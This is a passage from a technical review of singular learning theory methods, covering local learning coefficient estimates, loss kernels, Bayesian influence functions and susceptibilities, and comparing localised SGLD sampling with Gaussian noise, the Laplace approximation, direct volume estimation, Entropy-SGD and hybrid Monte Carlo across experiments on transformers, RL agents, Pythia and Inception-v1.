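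The posterior favours solutions with low free energy, which is approximately nL_n(w*) + λ log n, so complexity (the LLC, λ) matters as well as loss. Suppose one solution has an LLC 20 lower than another but a loss 0.01 higher. The posterior favours the simpler solution while n/log n is below 20/0.01 = 2,000, or up to about 20,000 examples, and the lower-loss solution after that.

Carroll and colleagues used this trade-off to explain why some transformers learn a general method and then abandon it. Each transformer is given pairs of inputs and noisy outputs from a hidden linear function and has to predict the next output. Each training run drew its hidden functions from a fixed set of M. A network can apply ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear function, or memorise the M functions and work out which one is in use. Memorising gives a lower training loss but fails on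 new functions.

For M between 16 and 128, the networks first came close to ridge regression and then specialised. At M = 128, the loss on new functions was lowest at step 14,700 of 150,000 and rose afterwards. If the trade-off explains this pattern, the memorising solution should become more complex as M grows, and should become more complex than ridge regression at about the values of M where the pattern appears.

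Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of the fully trained networks. Networks trained with a large M settled on ridge regression, and their estimates converged to a common value. The estimates for the memorising networks rose with M and crossed that value as the detour began to appear.

Two results fit the Bayesian account less well. The memorising networks' estimates stopped rising once M exceeded 32, which surprised the researchers and may mean that these networks only partly implement the ideal memorising solution. The account also predicts that networks eventually leave the ridge solution at any finite M, but those with M of 362 or more never did. The estimates also come from the end of training, so those for the ridge solution measure networks that ended there rather than networks that passed through it.

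### LLC estimates over the course of training

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* tracks the LLC of a reinforcement learning agent during training. The agent controls a mouse on an 11 × 11 grid and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The reward shrinks by 2% with each extra step. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and can be anywhere in the rest. In place of the loss, the estimator uses regret, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the agent's own.

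The agents went through long stages of steady behaviour separated by fast transitions. At each transition the regret fell and the LLC estimate rose sharply. These are the averages over 25 agents:

| Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28.42 | 5.65 |
| Heads for the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.17 | 47.04 |
| Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.69 | 85.21 |

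During the last stage, the LLC estimate gradually fell although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. The researchers attribute the fall to the network representing the same policy in increasingly simple ways. If so, the LLC can reveal changes that tests of behaviour would miss.

The absolute values are harder to interpret. The researchers sampled at nβ = 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means the draws had an average regret 0.33 above that of the trained agent. An episode's reward cannot exceed 1, so the draws around the best agents had lost about a third of the largest possible reward and were not close to optimal. Agents that earn little reward also have less of it to lose, which may lower the estimates for the earlier stages.

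The researchers describe three ways in which their settings could fail:

- With a low γ, a high nβ and small steps, the sampler trains the agent further, and many draws perform better than w*.
- With a low γ, a low nβ and large steps, most draws perform no better than a generic policy. Regret has an upper limit, so it gives the sampler little guidance there.
- With a high γ and a low nβ, the regret hardly rises, and noise hides the difference.

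The experiments used γ = 200 and five chains of 6,000 steps, because the chains' average regret varied more than losses usually do in supervised learning.

One can also follow a single component by estimating its refined LLC, for which only that component's weights vary. Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for the attention heads of a language model. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning*, the estimates showed the heads taking on different roles during training. The loss of the whole network would not have revealed this, because it does not separate the heads.

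### Checking the LLC against compression

If many weights near w* have low loss, we should be able to store the network less precisely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects the two ideas through minimum description length, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest message that conveys both a model and its data. The paper proves that some code exceeds the ideal length by only λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded amount. λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity for the whole model class, which must be able to represent the data distribution exactly.

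For λ = 1,000 and a million examples, the leading term is about 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. For a non-degenerate model with a million weights, it is 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

A less formal argument covers rounding, which engineers call quantisation. Suppose that rounding puts each weight on a grid with spacing h. The grid cell around w* has a volume of about h^d, and it can fit inside the low-loss set only if this is no more than V(ε). With V(ε) ≈ ε^λ, the number of bits needed per weight is

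log₂(1/h) = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on checkpoints of the Pythia language models, which have between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each checkpoint's weights to fewer and fewer levels and recorded the fewest levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more levels. Linear fits to this relationship had an R² of at least 0.98, although they left out some checkpoints.

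They sampled at nβ = 30 and γ = 300 with preconditioned SGLD, using four chains of 200 steps, or 100 steps for models with at least a billion weights. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU.

This is useful evidence because no one knows the true LLC of a large transformer, and rounding doesn't use a sampler. But the LLC estimate and the number of levels both increase over a training run. Urdshals and colleagues found that the curves look similar when plotted against the training step, so any quantity that rises smoothly during training might fit about as well. Comparing networks with the same training time and loss but different LLCs would be a harder test.

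The experiment also gives little support to the formula itself. At a tolerance of ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula predicts λ/d bits per weight. A model that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of 10.8, so at nβ = 30, an LLC estimate above about 300 would mean that the draws were close to random guessing. The prediction for Pythia-6.9B is therefore practically zero bits per weight.

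The missing bits probably come from the volume law's constant c, which the formula omits. In a network with d weights, c can contain a factor for each weight and so add several bits per weight. The fits also use the number of levels, whereas the formula concerns its logarithm.

The relationship was weaker for other forms of compression. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, checkpoints with higher LLCs again mostly tolerated less compression, but the trend flattened late in the training of Pythia-6.9B. When they removed random attention heads, the loss curves were too irregular to compare with the LLC. They also report that their LLC estimates change with the temperature, and they regard the estimates as meaningful only up to that effect.

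### The variance of one input's loss

An average over the training set hides differences between inputs. The variance of a single input's loss over the draws shows how sensitive the network's answer on that input is to movement near w*:

K(z, z) = Var[ℓ(z; w)]

In the invented table, the losses on A average 0.3, and the five draws differ from this average by −0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and −0.2. The squares of these differences add up to 0.10, and dividing by 4, one less than the number of draws, gives a variance of 0.025. The same calculation gives 0.065 for B and 0.025 for C. The network's answer on B therefore depends more on the exact weights than its answers on A and C do.

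Added up over the training set, these variances estimate another quantity from Watanabe's theory, the singular fluctuation ν. Suppose one averages the predictions of all the draws. Their error on new data is then higher than their error on the training data by about 2ν/n. (Adam and colleagues leave out the factor n when they define ν.) With the loss as a negative log-likelihood, the estimate is

ν̂ = (β/2) Σᵢ Var[ℓ(zᵢ; w)]

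The estimate ν̂ equals nβ/2 times the average variance. When the loss is quadratic and the model fits the data distribution, ν̂ has the same expected value as the LLC estimate. The two estimates can differ for degenerate solutions and for models that fit the data imperfectly.

Adam and colleagues used the variances to look for memorised images. They gave 1,000 ImageNet training images random wrong labels and trained Inception-v1 until it converged. The network can classify a correctly labelled dog using the same features it uses for thousands of other dogs, but to classify a dog as a "castle" it needs weights that make an exception for that image. Adam and colleagues expected small weight changes to destroy these exceptions more easily than the shared features.

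The mislabelled images had a mean variance of 2.138, compared with 1.112 for the others. Using the variance to detect mislabelled images gave an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 95.8%, meaning that a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher variance than a randomly chosen normal one about 96% of the time. The mislabelled images also formed their own cluster in a map based on the loss kernel.

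This is a strong result, but it does not by itself make the variance a practical filter, because only about 0.08% of the training images are mislabelled. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch half of the mislabelled images would also flag about 9,300 normal ones, so about 5% of the flagged images would have wrong labels. Random labels are probably also easier to detect than human mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of dog.

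The variances depend on nβ and γ, which were 20 and 4,000 in this experiment. When the Gaussian dominates and losses change roughly linearly with the weights, doubling γ halves every variance without changing the ranking. A variance such as 2.138 therefore means little without the values of nβ and γ.

The localising Gaussian depends on the training data, unlike the theory's prior, and this strongly affects the estimated singular fluctuation, ν̂. A typical variance of 1.112 gives ν̂ = 11, which implies a gap of only 0.00002 between the losses on new and training images, far smaller than image classifiers usually have.

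### The covariance of two inputs' losses

The loss kernel extends the variance to pairs of inputs:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

For A and B in the invented table, multiplying their deviations in each draw and adding the products gives 0.15. Dividing by 4 gives a covariance of 0.0375. For A and C, the products cancel, so the covariance is zero.

Inputs whose losses vary a lot tend to have large covariances with many others, so Adam and colleagues usually divide each covariance by the two losses' standard deviations to get the correlation R, which is 0.93 for A and B. Five draws are far too few to trust this value in practice, because the correlation between unrelated losses would have a standard deviation of about 0.5.

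When two tasks use separate weights, the Gibbs factor splits into a product, as in the earlier two-weight example. Adam and colleagues complete the proof that such tasks have zero covariance by showing that the Gaussian splits too, because the squared distance from w* is a sum over the two sets of weights. The two sets are therefore independent under the whole density, so a loss that depends only on one has zero covariance with a loss that depends only on the other.

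The researchers doubt that real networks divide so neatly. Many units respond to several unrelated features (polysemanticity), and the mechanisms may separate only after a change of coordinates.

A small example shows why the coordinates matter. Suppose w* = 0 and the two tasks have losses w₁² and (w₁ + w₂)², each counting for half of the mean loss. In the coordinates u = w₁ and v = w₁ + w₂, each task's loss depends on only one coordinate. But the Gaussian penalises w₁² + w₂² = u² + (v − u)², which does not split into separate terms for u and v. At nβ = 20, the correlation between the two losses is about 0.002 for γ = 1 and 0.50 for γ = 4,000. The Gaussian therefore creates nearly all the correlation at γ = 4,000.

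A pure rotation of the coordinates would cause no such problem, because the Gaussian is the same in every direction.

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose one loss changes by w and another by w², where w is distributed symmetrically around zero. Their covariance is zero, although both depend entirely on the same weight. A covariance near zero is therefore consistent with separate mechanisms but does not establish them.

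### Testing the kernel on modular arithmetic

Adam and colleagues tested the prediction on the modular-arithmetic transformer, which had learned addition and division perfectly. They computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task, and then ran UMAP with 1 − R as the distance between inputs. UMAP is an algorithm that draws a flat map in which near neighbours stay close.

The map had one cluster for addition and one for division. A small third cluster contained the divisions of zero, which are trivial because the answer is always zero. Covariances between the tasks were mostly near zero, while many within a task were much larger.

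The paper also reports an AUC of 0.931 for telling the tasks apart. This figure comes from the mean change in loss on each input, E[ℓ(z; w)] − ℓ(z; w*), after normalisation and projection onto a single axis, and does not measure the accuracy of the kernel. The means therefore already contain much of the information about the task.

The experiment's design may have made it easier for the kernel to separate the tasks. Each task had its own tokens for the same numbers, so some weights in the first and last layers served only one task from the start. The researchers chose this design to encourage separate mechanisms. They say they don't understand the network well enough to know whether it meets the theorem's conditions. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy would show how much of the separation comes from the tokens alone.

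### What the kernel found in ImageNet

For Inception-v1, no one knows the correct grouping of the images in advance. Adam and colleagues computed the kernel for 10,000 validation images and compared it with the WordNet hierarchy of categories. The map had animals on one side and objects on the other, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, primates, birds, crustaceans and insects had separate regions among the animals. Musical instruments and vehicles also formed groups.

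The lift described earlier was above 1, so neighbours shared WordNet categories more often than expected by chance. The effect was strongest for images with very specific labels and for shared categories of intermediate breadth. Very broad categories contain so many images that two images often share one by chance, and very narrow categories often contain few other labels.

Some neighbours were alike more in appearance than in category. A fluffy coat was close to fluffy animals, round objects were close to other round objects, and cluttered rooms were close to other cluttered rooms. The experiment on colour showed that the balance between appearance and category depends on γ.

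The groups appeared in stages during training. A rough division between animals and objects was visible by step 710, and dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388. Many smaller groups had separated by step 3,290, and the map had taken its final shape by step 5,298.

A comparison of internal activations might produce much the same map, because dogs look alike and the network gives them similar outputs. So the map does not show that sampling reveals something other methods would miss. Adam and colleagues leave open how their kernel relates to similarity of activations.

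### Tracing a prediction to training examples

The same covariance can answer a question about training data: how would the network's loss on a test input change if one training example counted for more? To derive this, give each training example its own inverse temperature βᵢ, so that the density becomes

p(w) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ βᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; w)) φ(w)

where φ is the Gaussian around w*. Let f(w) be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on the test input. Its average is a ratio:

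E[f] = N/Z, with N = ∫ f(w) exp(−Σᵢ βᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; w)) φ(w) dw

Z is the same integral without f. Differentiating with respect to βᵢ brings down a factor −ℓ(zᵢ; w) in both integrals. The quotient rule then gives

∂E[f]/∂βᵢ = −E[f ℓ(zᵢ)] + E[f] E[ℓ(zᵢ)] = −Cov[f, ℓ(zᵢ)]

This is the Bayesian influence function (BIF). If f is the loss on a test input, the BIF is the negative of the loss kernel. Adam and colleagues trace the idea to older work on Bayesian sensitivity analysis and credit Kreer and colleagues (2025) with adapting it to ordinary trained networks by sampling around w*.

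Suppose B in the invented table is one of 1,000 training examples, so that β = 20/1,000 = 0.02. Removing B lowers its own βᵢ from 0.02 to zero. The average loss on A then rises by 0.02 × 0.0375 = 0.00075, to first order. Including B had kept the loss on A lower, because weight changes that reduce the loss on one tend to reduce it on the other.

The classical influence function instead asks how the minimum of the training loss moves when one example counts for more. With H as the Hessian of the mean training loss, its formula is

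−(1/n) ∇f(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; w*)

At a degenerate solution, H has zero eigenvalues and no inverse. Even where an inverse exists, it has d² entries. For a network with 7 million weights, storing them at four bytes each would take about 200 terabytes, so practical methods approximate the inverse. The BIF replaces the inverse with an average over draws, which exists at any w*.

In the simplest case, the two methods are closely related. If the training loss is quadratic around w*, and f and ℓ are approximately linear, the BIF becomes

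−∇f(w*)ᵀ (nβH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; w*)

where I is the identity matrix. With β = 1 and γ = 0, this is the classical formula. A positive γ acts like damping, the small multiple of the identity that people often add to a Hessian to make it invertible. Sampling can only give a different answer where the loss is not quadratic over the distance that the draws cover.

When γ is large, the formula reduces to −∇f(w*)ᵀ∇ℓ(zᵢ; w*)/γ, which measures only how similar the two gradients are. The main Inception-v1 settings may be close to this case, because they amount to a damping of γ/(nβ) = 200. A fair comparison with Hessian-based methods should therefore try several damping levels and include plain gradient similarity. The most direct test is to remove groups of training examples, retrain the network and see which method best predicts the changes in loss.

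The effect of retraining can also differ from the BIF's estimate, because the Gaussian stays centred on the original w*. For a typical mislabelled image in the Inception-v1 experiment, the formula predicts that removing the image would raise the average loss on it by about 0.00003. A network retrained without the image would not be trained on its wrong label, so its loss on that image would probably be far higher. The BIF is therefore more credible for ranking training examples than for predicting the effect of retraining.

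### Susceptibilities

Baker and colleagues (2025) study how measurements respond to a change in the data distribution as a whole, such as a small increase in the share of code in the training text. They call this response a susceptibility. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* describes susceptibilities as measuring how the refined LLC of a component changes when the data distribution shifts slightly.

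The derivation is almost the same as for the BIF. Let L′ be the mean loss on the additional data, and replace the training loss with (1 − h)L_n + hL′, where h is the share of the new data. For a quantity f that does not itself depend on h, the rate of change at h = 0 is

dE[f]/dh = −nβ Cov[f, L′ − L_n]

In the invented table, let f be the loss on A and let the additional data resemble B. The loss on A has a covariance of 0.0375 with the loss on B and 0.007 with the mean training loss. The rate of change is therefore −20 × (0.0375 − 0.007) = −0.61, so moving 1% of the weight to data like B lowers the average loss on A by about 0.006.

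A refined LLC needs one more term, because its formula contains the training loss, which also changes with h. Writing ΔL for L′ − L_n, the estimate changes at the rate

nβ (E[ΔL] − ΔL(w*)) − (nβ)² Cov[L_n, ΔL]

where only the component's weights vary between draws. The first term reflects the change in the loss being averaged, and the second reflects the change in which weights the sampler visits. At nβ = 30, any error in the covariance counts 900 times over, so susceptibilities need more draws than the LLC itself.

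Repeating this for several components and kinds of data could show which components respond to which patterns. For reinforcement learning, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* proposes changing the reward or the distribution of starting positions instead. The same paper describes patterning, a method by Wang and Murfet (2026) that uses susceptibilities to choose training data that should promote a desired behaviour.

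### Coupling is not cause

Adam and colleagues stress that their kernel shows correlation rather than causation. If the losses on a husky and a malamute rise and fall together, the same weight changes affect both. The covariance does not show whether the shared weights detect fur, detect edges that appear in every photograph, or lie in the final layer.

The derivative formulas describe how a change in the data affects the average over the localised posterior. They do not identify the part of the network that produces this effect, and retraining on the changed data could have a different result.

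To find a cause, a researcher has to intervene in the network's computation. For example, they can switch off a unit that might detect fur and check whether the losses on both dogs rise while those on hairless animals stay the same. They can use the kernel to choose which pairs of images to test.

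## Comparison with simpler ways of perturbing weights

Localised sampling requires gradient computations, tuning and long chains. Simpler ways to study how a network responds to changes in its weights are to add random noise to w*, fit a Gaussian using the curvature at w*, or measure how far the low-loss region extends. These methods usually take less computation and are good enough for some purposes.

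### Gaussian noise as a control

Setting β = 0 removes the loss from the localised posterior and leaves a Gaussian around w* with variance 1/γ in each direction. Sampling from this Gaussian requires only a random number generator, with no gradients, burn-in or step size.

For a loss kernel, adding noise to the weights takes roughly half as much computation as SGLD if SGLD's draws are thinned. In flat directions, the 7,500 draws behind the main Inception-v1 kernel carry about as much information as 790 independent ones. Running 790 noisy networks on 10,000 images takes 7.9 million forward passes, while the published kernel took the equivalent of about 82 million. Most of that difference comes from recording near-duplicate draws. If Adam and colleagues had kept only every tenth draw, SGLD would have needed the equivalent of about 14 million passes.

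The two densities differ most in steep directions, where the loss term keeps the posterior's draws close to the trained weights but has no effect on the noise. In the earlier example with curvatures of 1,000, 10 and 0, the posterior at nβ = 20 and γ = 1 gives an LLC estimate of 1.00, about half the number of curved directions. Gaussian noise with the same γ gives 10,100, because its estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures. The densities nearly coincide only when γ/(nβ) is well above every curvature.

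This suggests a control for any result from localised sampling: repeat the measurement with the loss gradient switched off and everything else unchanged. Three details matter:

- If the original chains were too short to reach the Gaussian's full width, the control needs chains of the same length. For the regression transformers, direct draws from the Gaussian would spread about 20 times too far.
- With preconditioned SGLD, the control should reuse the original run's step size for each weight.
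- At the same γ, the noisy networks have higher losses than the posterior's draws. A second control should raise γ until the average losses match.

If the noise gives the same nearest neighbours or the same ordering of checkpoints, the result does not depend on the loss term. It may still be true of the network, but it describes how the network responds to random perturbations and gives no specific information about the low-loss set.

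Adam and colleagues report no such control for the loss kernel. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran one for SGLD on the language model Pythia-1B, using a matched run without the loss gradient. With the usual localisation, SGLD moved each weight by several times its own magnitude and changed the model's predictions. With localisation strong enough to preserve the predictions, only the prior influenced the draws, so they were effectively Gaussian noise. SGLD did not usefully explore a low-loss set in either setting. The result covers only one model, but it is a good reason to run the control before interpreting LLC estimates for large language models.

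Ji and colleagues instead perturb one attention head or multilayer perceptron (MLP) at a time and restrict the draws to a region where the predictions stay the same. They scale each movement by the typical size of the weights in the matrix being moved. They replace the training loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the trained model's predictions, which makes w* an exact minimum.

They used this method to study how Pythia-1B learns to match brackets. They had already intervened on the network's activations to identify a circuit that does the task. They then followed all 144 heads and MLPs over 154 training checkpoints. One of their measures was the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is the Hessian of the KL divergence at w*. One could estimate this trace by adding small Gaussian noise to the weights, because the noise raises the divergence by the trace divided by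 2γ.

Changes in the trace between adjacent checkpoints correlated with changes in a component's causal effect (median partial rank correlation 0.51), but this mostly reflected a trend shared across the whole model. The LLC-style count of constrained directions at high nβ was more specific to each component, although it did not track the growth of components already in the circuit. The average rise in loss under Gaussian noise cannot give this count, but the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix give its quadratic part without sampling.

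### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the loss near w* with its second-order expansion. If the gradient at w* is zero, the localised posterior becomes a Gaussian with covariance

(nβH + γI)⁻¹

where H is the Hessian. The LLC estimate then follows the earlier formula for a quadratic loss, which Ji and colleagues identify as half the "effective number of well-determined parameters" that MacKay introduced in 1992. Once the eigenvalues are known, the formula gives the estimate at every nβ and γ. Finding them is the expensive part, so in practice people treat one component at a time or keep only the diagonal.

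The approximation fails, for example, on the loss w₁²w₂², whose second derivatives (2w₂², 2w₁² and 4w₁w₂) are all zero at the origin. Without the γ term, the covariance would be the inverse of a zero matrix, which does not exist. With γ as damping, the covariance is I/γ, so the approximation is just Gaussian noise. The table compares the results at nβ = 72,382 and γ = 1.

| Calculation | Result |
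|---|---|
| True LLC | 0.5 |
| LLC estimate from the exact localised posterior | 0.43 |
| Laplace formula | 0 |
| LLC estimate from Laplace draws, using the true loss | 72,382 |

The exact posterior average is below 0.5 because of the logarithmic factor in the volume law. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses the same loss to test localised SGLD, with exact gradients and an inverse temperature of 10,000. At that inverse temperature and γ = 1, the exact average is 0.41, which is a useful target for testing a sampler.

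The Laplace approximation can handle simpler kinds of degeneracy. Ji and colleagues prove that the LLC is half the rank of the derivative of the network's responses if this rank is constant near w*. The one-unit network at (3, 4) meets this condition, and the Laplace formula correctly gives 0.50 at nβ = 20 and γ = 1. But the Laplace draws follow a straight line while the valley curves away, so an estimate from the draws' true losses is 7.4. At γ = 100, the draws stay close enough to w* that the formula and the estimate both give 0.42.

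Damping makes the approximation adequate when it keeps the draws where the loss is nearly quadratic. In a direction where the loss rises as cw⁴, this requires γ well above √(3cnβ). For a loss of w₁²w₂², γ must be well above √(nβ), which is 269 at nβ = 72,382. At such a high γ, however, the exact posterior also gives an LLC estimate close to zero. The approximation then accurately describes a density that contains almost no information about the degeneracy.

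Negative curvature is another obstacle. *Entropy-SGD* (Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues, 2016) reports the exact Hessian eigenvalues of a convolutional network with about 47,000 weights, trained on MNIST. About 94% were within 0.0001 of zero, the largest was almost 40 and the lowest was −0.46. For this network, the Laplace covariance exists only if γ exceeds 0.46nβ. That threshold is about 9 at nβ = 20, but about 2,500 at the theoretical nβ of 5,450 for 60,000 images. Damping that strong would also suppress most directions with curvature below 0.46. The Fisher matrix avoids this problem because it has no negative eigenvalues.

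Ji and colleagues evaluate both the true loss and its quadratic approximation on the same draws to find out what sampling adds. The difference between the two averages is the part of the LLC estimate that curvature does not explain. If it is small, the eigenvalues alone would have given nearly the same estimate.

### Measuring the volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose estimate volume from the distance r to the edge of the low-cost region in random directions, finding each r by binary search. Strictly, this measures the volume of a star domain, a region that contains the whole straight line from w* to each of its points. Their main cost function is the KL divergence from the trained network's predictions, with a threshold of 0.01 nats, and they typically use 100 directions. If each search takes 20 evaluations, the estimate needs 2,000 evaluations of the network on the test inputs. It needs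 no gradients, except any used to improve the choice of directions.

The average of r^d gives an unbiased estimate of the volume, but its logarithm is biased downwards. Scherlis and Belrose show that, for a high-dimensional ellipsoid, r² in a random direction is usually close to the harmonic mean of the squared axis lengths, whereas the volume depends on the geometric mean. If half the axes have length 1 and half have length 100, almost every random direction gives r ≈ 1.4, while a ball with the same volume has radius 10. For their smallest network, which has 4,810 weights, an error of this size would make the estimated volume about 4,100 orders of magnitude too small.

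By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by at least m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. A larger estimate is therefore almost certainly a better one, so Scherlis and Belrose can compare corrections without knowing the true volume. Their correction stretches the random directions towards those they expect to be flat, then divides out the effect of the stretching. In the small network, they were surprised to find that stretching by the full Hessian hardly helped. Stretching by only the Hessian's diagonal worked much better, as did using the Adam optimiser's running average of squared gradients.

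Scherlis and Belrose estimate a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance that weights drawn from the initialisation distribution would match the trained Pythia 31M to within the threshold. The estimated volume shrank as the model trained. It was also smaller for an image classifier deliberately trained to generalise badly than for a normal one, even though the calculation did not use the data that the classifier had been trained to get wrong. These comparisons are plausible, but nobody knows how close the estimates are to the true volumes. Scherlis and Belrose propose checking them with SGLD at a series of temperatures, but have not yet done so.

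Their volumes also grew with the threshold ε at a rate consistent with an exponent of d/2, far above published LLC estimates. They suggest that the KL cost or the Gaussian initialisation distribution may explain this, but the estimator itself could also be responsible. With a quadratic cost, r is proportional to √ε in any direction with some curvature, so r^d is proportional to ε^(d/2). Almost every random direction has some curvature, even if most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero. One should therefore not read an LLC from this slope.

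On a logarithmic scale, the volume estimate is almost equal to its largest single sample. A volume-weighted average of the losses would therefore depend on one direction and could not replace an average over posterior draws.

### Local entropy as a training objective

Entropy-SGD, mentioned earlier as an optimiser built on nearly the same density, looks for weights w that maximise the local entropy:

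F(w) = log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w′ − w‖²) dw′

Here L is the mean loss, so F is the logarithm of the localised posterior's normalising constant at nβ = 1, with w as the centre. F is high where the loss is low over a wide region. In one dimension, F is 2.2 higher for a wide valley with loss 0.1 and curvature 1 than for a deeper, narrower one with loss 0 and curvature 100 when γ = 0.01, but 0.1 lower when γ = 10,000. Chaudhari and colleagues usually increase γ during training, so the optimiser first moves towards broad valleys and then responds to finer detail.

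The gradient of F is γ(E[w′] − w), so gradient ascent on F moves w towards the average of the draws. The optimiser runs 5 to 20 SGLD steps, moves w towards their weighted average and repeats. Chaudhari and colleagues' code multiplies the noise by between 0.0001 and 0.001. Even at 0.001, this corresponds to nβ = 2 million instead of 1, before counting minibatch noise. At their initial MNIST settings, the pull towards w would take about 100,000 steps to act, but each inner run has only 20. These settings can work for an optimiser, which needs only a direction to move in, but they would give a poor LLC estimate.

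On three image classifiers, the test error was within 0.1 percentage points of standard training. On the Penn Tree Bank, a text-prediction task, perplexity fell from 78.6 to 77.7 (lower is better), with fewer than half as many passes through the data. These results are modest evidence that local entropy helps training, but they do not test how well the density works as a measuring instrument.

### Hybrid Monte Carlo as a reference

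In *Controlled Langevin dynamics for sampling of feedforward neural networks trained with minibatches*, Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026) sample low-loss weights without tying them to one solution. The penalty in their density pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards w*. Their exact reference is hybrid Monte Carlo, another name for the full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo described earlier. It took at least 3.2 seconds per sample for a network with a million weights, compared with about 0.03 seconds for minibatch methods.

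The new sampler, pseudo-Langevin dynamics, estimates the minibatch noise on each weight and adds correspondingly less noise of its own. It also gives each weight a mass that keeps minibatch noise a small share of the total. It therefore corrects each weight separately, whereas the thermostat described earlier adjusts one friction value for the whole network.

The tests used fully connected networks with about 11,000, 102,000 and 1 million weights on an artificial task with ten classes. In the smallest network, the new sampler's average loss, weight norm and training error differed from those of hybrid Monte Carlo by about 2%. In the largest network, the new sampler moved through weight space fastest, followed by preconditioned SGLD, while hybrid Monte Carlo and SGHMC hardly moved.

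Zambon and colleagues report a result that matters for loss kernels. They tuned preconditioned SGLD so that its average loss was within 2% of the hybrid Monte Carlo value, but in the largest network its average squared weight norm was still about 30% higher than with the new sampler. At least one of the two samplers must therefore be drawing from the wrong distribution, despite the close agreement in average loss. Zambon and colleagues omitted the same drift term from preconditioned SGLD as Hitchcock and Hoogland did, which may explain the difference in norm.

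In the largest network, lowering the temperature until nβ passed about 5 million, roughly the number of training examples, made the average loss fall suddenly and the network begin to overfit. At nβ = 10 million, the training error was 1.4% and the test error about 17%. On the hotter side of the transition, the test error was 11.3%, almost the same as the 11.2% from Adam with early stopping. Maurer and colleagues also place the start of their cold regime at nβ = n. Sampling had no clear advantage as a way of training. On MNIST, Adam reached an error of 0.62% with a convolutional network, compared with 0.82% for the new sampler.

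### Choosing a method

In the table, "test" means that a published experiment supports the choice, and "argument" means that only reasoning does.

| Purpose | Method | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether the loss term affects a result | Gaussian noise in a matched run | Test for SGLD on Pythia-1B; argument for loss kernels |
| Tracking how sensitive components are during training | Fisher trace, estimated from small Gaussian noise | Test for the trace; argument for estimating it from noise |
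| Estimating an LLC where the loss is nearly quadratic | Damped Laplace approximation | Argument |
| Estimating an LLC at a more degenerate solution | Localised SGLD, with preconditioning for large networks | Test on deep linear networks |
| Computing a loss kernel or Bayesian influence function | Localised SGLD, with Gaussian noise as a control | Argument that it improves on noise |
| Comparing the volumes around two networks | Direct volume estimation | Test of the ordering, without known true volumes |
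| Training towards wide valleys | Entropy-SGD | Test, with small gains |
| Checking a sampler on a small network | Hybrid Monte Carlo | Test without localisation; argument with it |
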